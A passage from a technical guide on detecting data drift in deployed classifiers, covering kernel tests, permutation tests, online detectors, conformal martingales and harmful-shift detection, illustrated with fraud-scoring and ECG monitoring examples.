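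A kernel is a function that measures how similar two rows are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

which is 1 for identical rows and close to 0 for rows much farther apart than the bandwidth $\sigma$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each sample to the average similarity across them. For $m$ reference rows $x_i$ and $n$ new rows $x'_i$, the estimate is

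$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x'_j)$$

The table gives the exact averages for the two payment columns with $\sigma = 1$. In the middle row, a software error attaches another customer's average to each payment, which is a more likely fault than a full flip.

| New correlation | Within reference | Within new | Across | MMD² |
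|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no change) | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.349 | 0.051 |
| −0.9 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

With 100 rows in each sample, chance moves the estimate by only about 0.01, so both changes are easy to detect.

There is no simple formula for how much MMD² varies by chance, so the detector estimates this with a permutation test. It pools the two samples, shuffles the labels "reference" and "new", and recomputes MMD². After many shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a value at least as large as the original. The test assumes that every row could equally well have been in either sample. This is false if a hospital's batch contains 500 heartbeats from one patient, and the test will then mostly detect that the beats come from the same person. Shuffling whole patients instead of single beats would avoid this if the batch contains enough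 patients.

The MMD² depends heavily on the bandwidth $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 10$, the MMD² of the full flip drops to 0.0003, which is less than the chance variation in samples of 100, because a very wide kernel is sensitive mainly to differences in the means. Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy* describes the usual remedy of setting $\sigma$ to the median distance between two rows, but this doesn't help when irrelevant columns dominate the distances. If the data has 18 additional unrelated standard normal columns, the median distance rises to about 6. The MMD² of the flip is then 0.0011, while the chance variation is 0.0019 with 100 rows per sample and 0.0002 with 1,000, so the issuer would probably miss the flip in the smaller samples and catch it in the larger ones. Like any distance-based score, MMD² also depends on the units of the columns and on how the issuer encodes categories.

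The least-squares density difference (LSDD) is a close relative. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the reference and the new data, it estimates

$$\mathrm{LSDD} = \int \big(p(x)-q(x)\big)^2\,dx$$

The method fits the difference between the two densities directly, as a weighted sum of Gaussian functions, because estimating each density separately and subtracting them would add up the errors of both. Its p-value also comes from a permutation test. MMD² with a very narrow Gaussian kernel is proportional to the integral of the squared difference, so one can think of MMD as a smoothed LSDD. Squaring the difference gives most weight to regions with many payments, so a few strange payments scattered over an otherwise empty region hardly affect the integral.

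### Tests that learn where to look

The issuer can also train a classifier to tell old payments from new ones, which avoids having to choose a kernel. It labels the reference rows 0 and the new rows 1, trains the classifier on part of the pooled data and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, no classifier can do better than guessing. Suppose the classifier is right on 54% of 1,000 held-out payments, half of them new. Guessing would do this well less than 1% of the time, so the issuer can conclude that the data have drifted.

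The changes this test can find depend on the model. For the flipped correlation, the best possible rule checks whether the two values have the same sign, and it is right 86% of the time. Boosted trees can learn this rule from the raw columns, but logistic regression would learn nothing, because the mean of each column is the same before and after. An analyst can also inspect the payments that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch. Alibi Detect can use cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, so that every row is used for both training and testing.

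A learned kernel applies the same idea to MMD. Seldon describes training a kernel to give high similarity to rows from the same sample and low similarity to rows from different ones. The detector then runs the permutation test on rows it did not use for training. Such a kernel could learn to ignore the 18 unrelated columns, but training it leaves fewer rows for the test, and the detector must train a new kernel for every batch.

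### Testing the classifier's own outputs

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the comparison that later work still uses as a reference point. They used images, mainly the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They changed the test images, for instance by adding noise, rotating them, removing images of one class or applying a simple adversarial attack. The changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They then tried to detect each change at the 5% significance level using samples of 10 to 10,000 images, and repeated everything on five random splits.

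They ran the tests on the raw pixels and on several shorter representations, including the softmax outputs of a classifier already trained on the original data. The table shows the average share of changes detected by some of the combinations of test and representation. They ran MMD only on up to 1,000 images, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the sample size.

| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
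|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the classifier's outputs | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| KS on every pixel | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| MMD on the code of an untrained autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| MMD on the pixels | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
| Chi-squared on the predicted classes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The classifier's outputs did best overall. One reason is probably the Bonferroni correction, which sets the level of each test at 0.5% for 10 outputs but at 0.0016% for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. Another reason is theoretical and applies to prior drift, where only the class frequencies change. If the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each class for each other class, is invertible, every change in the class frequencies also changes the frequencies of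 its predictions. Rabanser and colleagues found the outputs useful well beyond this case.

Detection depended on the share of images that had changed. With 1,000 images, KS tests on the outputs detected 54% of changes that affected a tenth of the images and 84% of those that affected all of them. Detection of adversarial images also depended on the representation tested. At 1,000 images, tests on the outputs detected the attack in 83% of cases. When Pullu and colleagues reran the experiment on raw CIFAR-10 pixels, KS tests detected none of the attacks and MMD detected 7%. The attack barely changes the pixel values but is designed to change the outputs. However, it was a crude attack that was not designed to evade a drift test, and Rabanser and colleagues do not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

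They were surprised that many separate KS tests did about as well as MMD. This is probably because most of the changes they chose altered individual pixels or outputs, and it doesn't contradict the example of the flipped correlation. Their tests also detected drift between the official training and test images of MNIST. In the training set, the sixes lean slightly to the right. The difference is real and detectable with a large sample, but it did no visible harm to the classifier.

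The issuer's classifier produces a single fraud score, so a KS test on that score needs no correction for multiple testing. The test takes little compute and is worth running, but it can't detect changes that leave the distribution of scores the same, such as a rise in scores for one kind of payment that is offset by a fall for another.

### Comparisons on tables

Recent comparisons on tabular data suggest that sampling and preparation can matter more than the choice of test. Pullu and colleagues, who work for the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, used a table of 137.5 million rows from its recommendation system. They kept 11 columns, including an artificial label, and partway through the table they changed the rule that produced this label. Depending on the scenario, the change was sudden, was gradual, or came and went. They compared 50 consecutive blocks of the table with a fixed reference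 sample.

The KS tests flagged every block, including those before the change, because of two columns of identifiers, such as the ID number of a product's owner. The reference sample was the first rows of one table, and each new sample was the first rows of a block, so they contained different identifiers. This produced a KS gap of about 0.20, while the changed label produced only about 0.06. The issuer would get the same result if it left customer numbers in its table. It should remove such columns and draw both samples the same way.

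An approximation of MMD gave the best results. It converts each row into 200 random wave-shaped features and compares the samples' averages for these features, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows. A block of 2.75 million rows took less than three seconds. The test flagged 80% of changed blocks and 3.2% of unchanged blocks when the change flipped 5 to 10% of the labels, but it detected no changes that flipped less than 0.6%.

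These figures come from one run per scenario, and the researchers set the alarm threshold on unchanged blocks that they also counted in the false positive rate. It is also unclear how much testing all columns together helped. The new labelling rule produces positive labels about twice as often as the old one (45% against 22%), so a chi-squared test on the label column alone might also have detected the change.

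Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on the Adult table, a census extract with 14 columns. He included the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring. It sorts a column into bins and adds up the differences between the shares $p_b$ and $q_b$ of the two samples in each bin:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

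A common rule is to raise an alarm when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.2, whatever the size of the batch. When there was no drift, this rule raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 rows and on fewer than 2 days with batches of 200. This is because, with ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly $9/n$ in a batch of $n$ rows, which is 0.18 for 50 rows and 0.045 for 200.

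The rest of the study is less convincing. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but his tables show identical numbers with and without it. He also applies the correction to MMD and LSDD, which do not need it because they test all columns at once. In his experiment, MMD never detected a shift of up to 20 years in people's ages, while the KS tests detected the largest shift on 90% of days. The listed preparation steps do not include scaling, and one column of the Adult table is a census weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands. If the rows were not scaled, a 20-year difference in age would have a negligible effect on the distance between them.

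In simulations in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), different distances worked best for detecting changes in the mean, the variance and the covariance, which suggests combining tests. The issuer could run `TabularDrift` on each column, MMD on all the columns together and a KS test on the fraud score. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, it would divide the 5% significance level among the three tests.

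### Changes that the context explains

All of these tests raise an alarm if the batch covers only part of what the reference data cover. Seldon's *Context-aware drift detection on ECGs* describes a heartbeat monitor trained on people of all ages during many activities, then used on one person at a time during a single activity. The new heartbeats always differ from the reference data as a whole, even when nothing is wrong. Making the test less sensitive would reduce these alarms but also hide real changes.

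Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, let the user name a context $c$ that may change freely, such as the activity or the time of day. Their test asks whether the data have the same distribution as before given the context:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x \mid c) = P_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c) \quad \text{for the contexts } c \text{ in the new batch}$$

Suppose the hospital has 500 reference recordings of people at rest and 500 of people on a treadmill, and all 500 new recordings come from the treadmill. An ordinary test on the pulse finds a large difference. The context-aware test compares the new recordings only with the 500 earlier treadmill recordings. An alarm then means that the new treadmill recordings differ from the earlier ones, perhaps because of a new electrode.

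The hospital in this example could select the matching reference data by hand, but this becomes difficult when the context is continuous or has several parts, such as age and temperature. The method therefore sets aside some of the new contexts, typically a quarter. For each one, it computes an MMD that gives more weight to pairs of rows whose contexts are both similar to it, then averages the results.

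The method trains a classifier to estimate the probability $e(c)$ that a row with context $c$ belongs to the new batch. It then reassigns each row to the new batch with that probability and recomputes the statistic. In the example, $e$ is 0 for resting recordings and 0.5 for treadmill recordings, so only treadmill recordings can move between batches. Ordinary shuffling would give the wrong p-value because it would also move resting recordings into the new batch, which breaks the link between batch and context.

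Cobb and Van Looveren compared this test with ordinary MMD and with a simpler method that first selects reference rows to match the new contexts. On artificial data, even a slightly narrower range of contexts made the ordinary test's false alarm rate badly wrong, while their test's rate stayed correct. Their test also detected real changes more often than the selection method, which still compares rows from different contexts and so adds noise.

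In another experiment, the context was an image classifier's predictions, and the images fell into six broad groups. The context-aware test was more sensitive than ordinary MMD when one or two groups had changed, and about equally sensitive when three or more had. If the issuer used fraud scores as the context, the test would allow for a rise in high-scoring payments as long as they resembled earlier payments with similar scores. A new kind of payment could still raise an alarm.

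The test is designed to ignore any change that the context explains, so the choice of context matters. If the issuer uses the fraud score as context, the test may miss a doubling of fraud. If it uses the merchant type, a surge in casino payments won't trigger an alarm. The reference data must also contain the contexts that occur in the new batch. If the hospital starts to monitor swimmers but has no earlier recordings of swimmers, there is nothing to compare the new recordings with.

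## How is a continuous stream watched for drift?

The issuer's payments never stop, so it has to repeat any batch test. If it runs one test a day at the 5% level and the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} = 0.79$$

A Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would lower the daily level to 0.17%, but it wouldn't cover tests after day 30. Batch size is also a problem because, as Seldon's *Online Drift Detection on the Wine Quality Dataset* notes, small batches miss slight drift, while large ones delay the alarm when drift is severe. The issuer could avoid the wait by testing the latest payments each time a new one arrives, but consecutive tests would then share almost all their data, which ordinary p-values don't take into account.

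### Run time and delay

Detectors for streams replace the significance level with a length of time. Let $T$ be the step at which a detector raises its first alarm, and $\tau$ the step at which the data change. The **expected run time (ERT)** is the average time to a false alarm, and the **expected detection delay (EDD)** is the average time from a change to the alarm, leaving out runs that had already ended in a false alarm:

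$$\mathrm{ERT} = \mathbb{E}[T \mid \text{no change}], \qquad \mathrm{EDD} = \mathbb{E}[T-\tau \mid T \ge \tau]$$

A longer expected run time (ERT) between false alarms also means slower detection of real drift. The daily test at the 5% level has an ERT of 20 days. If the fraud scores rise enough to move their daily average by two standard errors, a one-sided test has a 64% chance of raising an alarm on any given day, so detection takes 1.6 days on average. To get an ERT of a year, the issuer has to lower the level to 0.27%. The daily chance of detection then falls to 22%, and detection takes 4.6 days on average.

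An average also doesn't show when false alarms occur. If the probability of a false alarm is the same at every step, about 10% of runs end in one within the first tenth of the ERT. The share can be much higher. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a detector can stop early in many runs and still have a long average if its other runs last long enough.

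### Sliding windows and simulated thresholds

Alibi Detect's `MMDDriftOnline` and `LSDDDriftOnline` keep the latest $W$ rows in a window and compare them with a fixed reference sample, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the least-squares density difference respectively. Each new row replaces the oldest, and the detector updates only the terms that change. For MMD, the time per update therefore grows linearly with the number of reference rows.

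Setting the threshold is the harder part because consecutive windows overlap. Two consecutive windows of $W$ rows share $W-1$ of them, so if the first raised no alarm, the second probably won't either. With a fixed threshold, the probability of a false alarm at each step, given no earlier alarm, starts at the chosen level and then falls to an unknown lower one. The detector runs longer than intended before a false alarm, but it also takes longer to detect real drift.

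Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) set the detection thresholds by simulation in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*. They draw $2W-1$ random rows from the reference data as an artificial stream, keep the remaining rows as the reference, and repeat this thousands of times. The first threshold is the value that a share $1/\mathrm{ERT}$ of the streams exceed in their first full window. They discard those streams, move the window by one row, and set the next threshold the same way on the remaining streams. After $W$ thresholds the values stop changing, because from then on every window has the same history of passed tests.

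In their experiments with 1,000 reference rows and a window of 25, the average run time differed from the requested one by about 1%, versus about 20 to 25% for two earlier methods. The MMD version was no slower to detect changes than an earlier MMD detector set to the same run time. They also tested a stream of tissue scans that switched from three hospitals to a fourth. With a requested run time of 5,000 scans, the average was 4,949. After the switch, the detector needed an average of 53 scans to detect the change, about half of its window of 100.

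Seldon recommends about ten times as many reference rows as the ERT, although Cobb and colleagues managed with far fewer. If the issuer handles 10,000 payments a day and accepts one false alarm a month, the ERT is 300,000 payments, so it would need 3 million reference rows. Setting up the MMD detector requires computing the similarity of every pair of these rows, or 9 trillion values. Sending the detector a random 1% of payments would be more practical, since the ERT would fall to 3,000 and the reference set to 30,000 rows. A window of 100 rows would then cover a day instead of a quarter of an hour.

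The library also has a detector that tests numeric columns separately. According to Seldon's *Online Cramér-von Mises*, it accepts several windows at once, so that a short one can react to severe drift while a long one accumulates evidence of slight drift. For $d$ columns, it sets the false alarm probability of each column at each step to

$$\beta = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\mathrm{ERT}}\right)^{1/d}$$

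With 20 columns and an ERT of 3,000, this is one in 60,000. If the columns depend on each other, the actual run time is longer than requested. Like other tests of single columns, this detector misses changes that affect only the correlations between columns.

A window of fixed length works better for some sizes of drift than others. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (2022) considers every possible change point in the stream so far. After $t$ observations, computing this directly would take time proportional to $t^3$ for each new observation, so the method uses an approximation.

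### Watching the error rate

If the issuer has true labels, it can watch the classifier's errors directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate $p_i$ over the first $i$ payments and its standard deviation $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$, and remembers their lowest values. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, a manual page of a Python library for data streams, gives two rules:

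$$p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min} \;\;\text{(warning)}, \qquad p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min} \;\;\text{(drift)}$$

DDM takes longer to detect drift after a long period of low error, because new errors have to raise the average of the whole record. If an error rate that has settled at 1% doubles after 10,000 payments, DDM typically needs about 2,500 more payments to report drift. If it doubles after a million, DDM typically needs about 20,000 more.

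ADWIN (adaptive windowing) splits its window of recent data at different points and compares the average error before and after each split. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it reports a change and discards the older part. For example, if the error rate rose from 1% to 5% in the last 2,000 of 10,000 payments, ADWIN would keep roughly those 2,000. The user doesn't have to guess how fast the drift will be. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) prove bounds on its false positive and false negative rates in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*.

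Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared ten error-based detectors, all at their default settings, on 16 streams. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM was slower but raised fewer false alarms. Most detectors did worse when the drift was gradual. Results also depended heavily on the classifier. On one artificial stream, DDM went an average of 238,456 rows between false alarms with a naive Bayes classifier and 1,408 with a decision tree.

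An overall error rate can also rise because the mix of classes has changed (Prati and de Faria, 2026, *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*). Suppose the issuer's classifier misses 30% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate payments. If fraud doubles from 0.5% to 1% of payments, the overall error rate rises from 0.65% to 0.80%, even though the error rate for each class is unchanged. Prati and de Faria recommend watching each class's error rate separately. In their experiments, a detector that did this raised no extra false alarms when only the class frequencies changed.

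Seldon's Alibi Detect can also be used here, because its online detector `FETDriftOnline` detects changes in the mean of a column of zeros and ones. But every error-based detector has to wait for labels. If cardholders take six weeks to dispute a charge, that adds six weeks to the detection delay.

### Betting that something has changed

Conformal test martingales offer a stronger guarantee against false alarms. Each new row gets an abnormality score $s_n$, and its p-value is the share of scores so far that are higher, with ties broken by a random number $u_n$ between 0 and 1:

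$$p_n = \frac{|\{i \le n : s_i > s_n\}| + u_n\,|\{i \le n : s_i = s_n\}|}{n}$$

If the rows are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 for any score and any distribution of the data.

An imaginary bettor now starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, multiply the capital at each step by

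$$f_\varepsilon(p) = 1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5), \qquad \varepsilon \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

With $\varepsilon = -1$, the bettor expects small p-values. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Fourteen payments in a row with a p-value of 0.1 would raise the capital above 100. Nobody knows in advance which way the p-values will move, so the method spreads the capital over all three bets and reallocates a little of it at every step.

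If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so the expected capital $S_n$ stays at 1. Such a process is called a martingale, and Ville's inequality limits how often it can grow large:

$$P(S_n \ge c \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the capital reaches $c$. The expected capital stays at 1, and every run that reached $c$ still holds at least $c$, so the probability of reaching $c$ is at most $1/c$. With $c = 100$, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the stream lasts and whenever the issuer decides to look. A detector with a finite ERT, by contrast, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

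The price is a slow response to late changes. While nothing changes, the capital usually shrinks, and the bettor must win back the losses before the alarm. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure therefore adds up the growth since every earlier step,

$$\psi_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{S_n}{S_i}$$

and raises an alarm when $\psi_n$ reaches $c$. This guarantees an ERT of at least $c$ but gives up the limit on ever raising a false alarm. A related procedure, CUSUM, uses the largest term instead of the sum.

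Vovk and colleagues tested all three procedures on a stream that switched from white to red wines. With scores based on a neural network's errors in predicting wine quality, the median delays were 55 wines for the plain martingale, 55 for CUSUM and 51 for Shiryaev–Roberts. The choice of score affected the delay far more than the choice of procedure. With the plain martingale, the median delay was 29 wines when the score was the distance to the nearest training wine, which needs no labels, and 720 when it was the absolute error of a support vector model. In some runs the capital eventually stopped growing because later wines were being compared with data that already included red wines.

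Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of the plain martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change, and the delay of the two restarted versions in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{ERT}}$. Their own detectors spread the bets afresh at every restart and learn the score from the data. For large ERT, their delay is at most about $\log(\mathrm{ERT})/D_{KL}$, where $D_{KL}$ is the divergence of the new distribution from the old. If a Gaussian mean shifts by 1.2 standard deviations, $D_{KL}$ is 0.72, so an ERT of 10,000 gives a bound of about 13 observations. The bound is asymptotic, so real delays may be longer.

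Standard martingales react to any change, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with weighted p-values. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. When it gives evidence that they have changed, the method starts estimating how much more common each kind of input has become and weights the earlier scores accordingly. For example, if older patients become more common, a new prediction error is compared mainly with earlier errors on older patients. The main martingale raises an alarm only if the weighting doesn't account for the change.

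On three tabular datasets, this method took 116 to 190 observations to detect harmful changes, while an earlier method with a comparable guarantee took 537 to 803. Unweighted martingales were just as fast, so the weighting reduces needless alarms but doesn't shorten the delay. The paper describes its Shiryaev–Roberts version as significantly faster than an earlier method that controls the ERT, which is true for two of the datasets. On the third, about bicycle rentals, the delays were practically equal (156 and 154 observations).

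Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theorem, which had left out a necessary assumption. The assumption is that a new row may depend on which rows came before it, but not on their order. An ECG violates this assumption because each reading depends strongly on the one just before it.

### Readings that depend on earlier readings

A first-order autoregressive series is a simple model of such dependence. Each reading keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous reading's deviation from the mean $\mu$ and adds independent noise:

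$$x_t - \mu = \varphi\,(x_{t-1} - \mu) + e_t$$

Two readings that are $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\varphi^k$. If the readings have variance $\sigma^2$, adding up these correlations gives the variance of the average of $n$ readings, for large $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\varphi^k\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}$$

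With $\varphi = 0.9$ the last factor is 19, so 1,000 readings carry about as much information about the mean as $1000/19 \approx 53$ independent ones. A test that assumes independence underestimates the standard error by a factor of 4.4. If it compares the average with a known mean at the 5% level, it raises a false alarm 65% of the time.

Simulated thresholds don't correct for dependence between observations over time. The method of Cobb and colleagues accounts for the overlap between windows, but it assumes independent observations and builds its artificial streams by drawing reference rows at random, which destroys their order. Exchangeability also fails, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the false alarms of a conformal martingale.

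The meaning of drift in time-series data isn't obvious. A series is usually considered unchanging if it is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same over time. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) argue in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* that stationarity is not a suitable criterion for the absence of drift. For example, a patient's pulse might wander slowly around a stable lifelong average. The series would be stationary, but a model trained on one week of it could fail the next week.

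The Ljung–Box test can check whether values in a series depend on earlier ones, by combining the squared correlations at several time lags. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) used it to confirm the dependence built into artificial streams. Drift itself produces dependence, as *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) argues, so a positive result doesn't reveal the cause. The hospital should therefore test a stretch of recording that it has good reason to consider normal.

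One remedy is to fit a forecasting model to normal data and test its residuals, the differences between readings and forecasts. If the model is right, the residuals are independent, and ordinary thresholds apply. But the forecasts partly adjust to a change, which makes it harder to detect. With $\varphi = 0.9$, a lasting jump of one standard deviation in the signal moves the first residual by 2.3 of its own standard deviations and every later one by only 0.23, so a test on a short window can easily miss the jump. A wrong model leaves some dependence in the residuals, and if the hospital refits the model too often, the model learns the drift as normal. *Autoregressive based Drift Detection Method* (2022) applies a similar idea to a classifier's error rate and reports very few false alarms on 11 datasets.

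Alternatively, the hospital can shuffle blocks of consecutive readings instead of single readings, much as it would shuffle whole patients instead of single beats. In the series above, the averages of neighbouring blocks of 100 readings have a correlation of only about 0.05. This method needs no forecasting model, but the detector must wait for each block to fill and has few blocks to compare. With three reference blocks and three new ones, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below 5%.

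A stream with daily and weekly cycles needs a seasonal reference. The issuer can compare payments made between 18:00 and 19:00 on a Friday with those from the same hour on earlier Fridays, or use the hour and weekday as the context in a context-aware test. But a year of data contains only 52 such hours, and a public holiday may resemble none of them. A seasonal reference also removes only the dependence caused by the cycle, so the issuer still needs residuals or blocks if one busy hour tends to follow another.

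All three remedies rely on assumptions that may be wrong, so the hospital should also replay normal recordings through the detector in their original order and count the alarms. This measures the actual time between false alarms, but only roughly unless the recordings are long. If the replay produces four false alarms, for example, the margin of error is about as large as the estimate.

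## Does a drift alarm mean that the classifier has got worse?

A change in the data can raise the classifier's error rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) created 7,273 artificial shifts in four tables. For each one, they removed most rows of one kind from the training data, such as 80% of those above a column's median, and gradually brought them back after deployment. They designed this to make the models fail on the missing rows, yet a test that used the true labels confirmed a rise in average error in only 17% of cases. Such a test can miss a small rise, so the true share may be higher.

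### Alarms without harm

Suppose the issuer's table records the version of each customer's banking app, and the classifier ignores this column. When the bank releases an update, most of the values change within a week and a chi-squared test on the column raises an alarm, but the classifier scores every payment as it would have before. Growth in the number of customers can also cause needless alarms, as Wu and colleagues found, because many detectors flag new customers' ordinary payments as unfamiliar.

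Even a change that affects the predictions may be harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call a shift harmful only if it raises the classifier's expected loss, or risk, by more than a tolerance that the user sets. They simulate two overlapping Gaussian classes, one of which makes up 25% of the original data. The best classifier for the original data has an error rate of 12.7%. If the share of that class rises to 75%, the error rate roughly doubles to 26.0%, but if it falls to 10%, the error rate drops to 8.7%. A drift test with enough data would raise an alarm in both cases.

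### Harm without an alarm

Now suppose the issuer's classifier marks all night-time purchases of electronics as fraudulent and everything else as legitimate. Thieves learn this and switch to small grocery purchases. At the same time, a few honest customers start buying electronics at night and a few stop buying groceries. The table shows 10,000 payments before and after the switch. None of the payments it leaves out are fraudulent.

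| Kind of payment | Payments, before and after | Frauds before | Frauds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics at night | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| Small grocery purchases | 1,000 | 1 | 40 |

The classifier used to catch 40 of 41 frauds and now catches one. If the payments within each kind also look the same as before, no test on unlabelled payments can detect the change. Any such test is a rule $\varphi$ that maps $n$ rows to 1 (alarm) or 0 (no alarm), and its probability of an alarm on independent rows is

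$$P(\text{alarm}) = \int \varphi(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\;dx_1\cdots dx_n$$

The labels do not appear in this formula. If $p(x)$ stays the same, so does the probability of an alarm, and a test with a false positive rate of 5% detects the switch 5% of the time. More data doesn't help, and neither does testing the classifier's outputs, its uncertainty or a second model's predictions, since the detector computes all of these from the same inputs.

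Real changes rarely cancel out completely, but their effect on the inputs can be small. If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent and only the thieves change their habits, the KS gap in any column can reach at most 0.005. The KS test needs about 148,000 rows in each sample before its alarm limit falls that low. A test on a rare merchant type might find the change sooner if the thieves choose that type.

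Without labels, one can identify some kinds of drift other than covariate drift if one is willing to make assumptions, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out. In that case, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) are too strict when they write in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that covariate drift is the only kind one can identify. For instance, *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) detects changes in the class frequencies without labels by assuming that the inputs within each class look the same as before. The thieves in the example violate this assumption, but one cannot tell this from unlabelled payments.

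### Losses under real shifts

How much performance a tabular classifier loses depends heavily on the shift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduced a collection of datasets for measuring this loss, at a time when most distribution-shift benchmarks covered images and text. Loza and colleagues later used three of these datasets to test tabular foundation models. AUROC fell most when models were tested on children from households at a different poverty level from those in the training data, and least when models trained to predict voter turnout elsewhere were tested on the Southern states. Models that did better on people from the training population also tended to do better on people from outside it, as TableShift had found for older models.

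These losses are uncertain. The credit table has only 278 familiar test rows, so its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. AUROC also doesn't measure some kinds of harm, such as any loss of precision from pure prior drift.

Averages can hide large differences between places and groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested TabPFN on data from three US states, using training data from the same state or a different one. The table gives TabPFN's scores out of 100, overall and for the group on which it did worst.

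| Test state | Same state: overall | Same state: worst group | Other state: overall | Other state: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts (other: Arizona) | 83.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 61.6 |
| Michigan (other: Massachusetts) | 77.7 | 63.5 | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| Arizona (other: Michigan) | 78.2 | 59.9 | 76.8 | 59.1 |

On average, performance fell by only 1.5 points when the state changed. But in Massachusetts, the worst group lost 15 points, while Michigan did better with data from Massachusetts than with its own. A drift alarm would not show which of these had happened.

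*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, TableShift's larger successor. According to *TabAbax* (2026), it has 142 datasets, 98 of them for classification, and some of its tables are split by time or by group. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that tuned conventional neural networks still lead on both kinds. This is partly because these tables tend to be large, since the foundation model matches the best competitors on those with up to 100,000 rows. Such rankings help the issuer choose a model, but they don't show how much accuracy that model will lose when its data drift.

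### Testing the classifier's uncertainty

Alibi Detect has a detector aimed at harm, `ClassifierUncertaintyDrift`. For each row, it computes the entropy of the classifier's class probabilities,

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\,\log p_k(x)$$

and then applies a KS test to the entropies of the reference data and the new batch. The reference rows should again come from outside the classifier's training data.

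The detector is based on the assumption that errors are concentrated where the classifier's confidence is low. A fraud score of 0.99 has the same entropy as one of 0.01, so a wave of fraud that the classifier detects with 99% confidence may not trigger an alarm, even though it would change the distribution of fraud scores. The KS test also reacts to a fall in entropy, so an alarm may mean that the classifier has become more confident, rightly or wrongly.

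### Models trained to disagree

Ginsberg and colleagues ask instead whether the training data determine the classifier's answers on the new batch. Their method, Detectron, trains a second classifier $g$ to agree with the original classifier $f$ on the training data and to disagree with it on the new rows. With $N$ classes, the loss on a new row is

$$\tilde\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \ne f(x)} \log g_c(x)$$

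which is lowest when $g$ spreads its probability evenly over all the classes that $f$ did not choose. The weight on this loss is so small that disagreeing on the entire batch counts for less than getting one more training row right.

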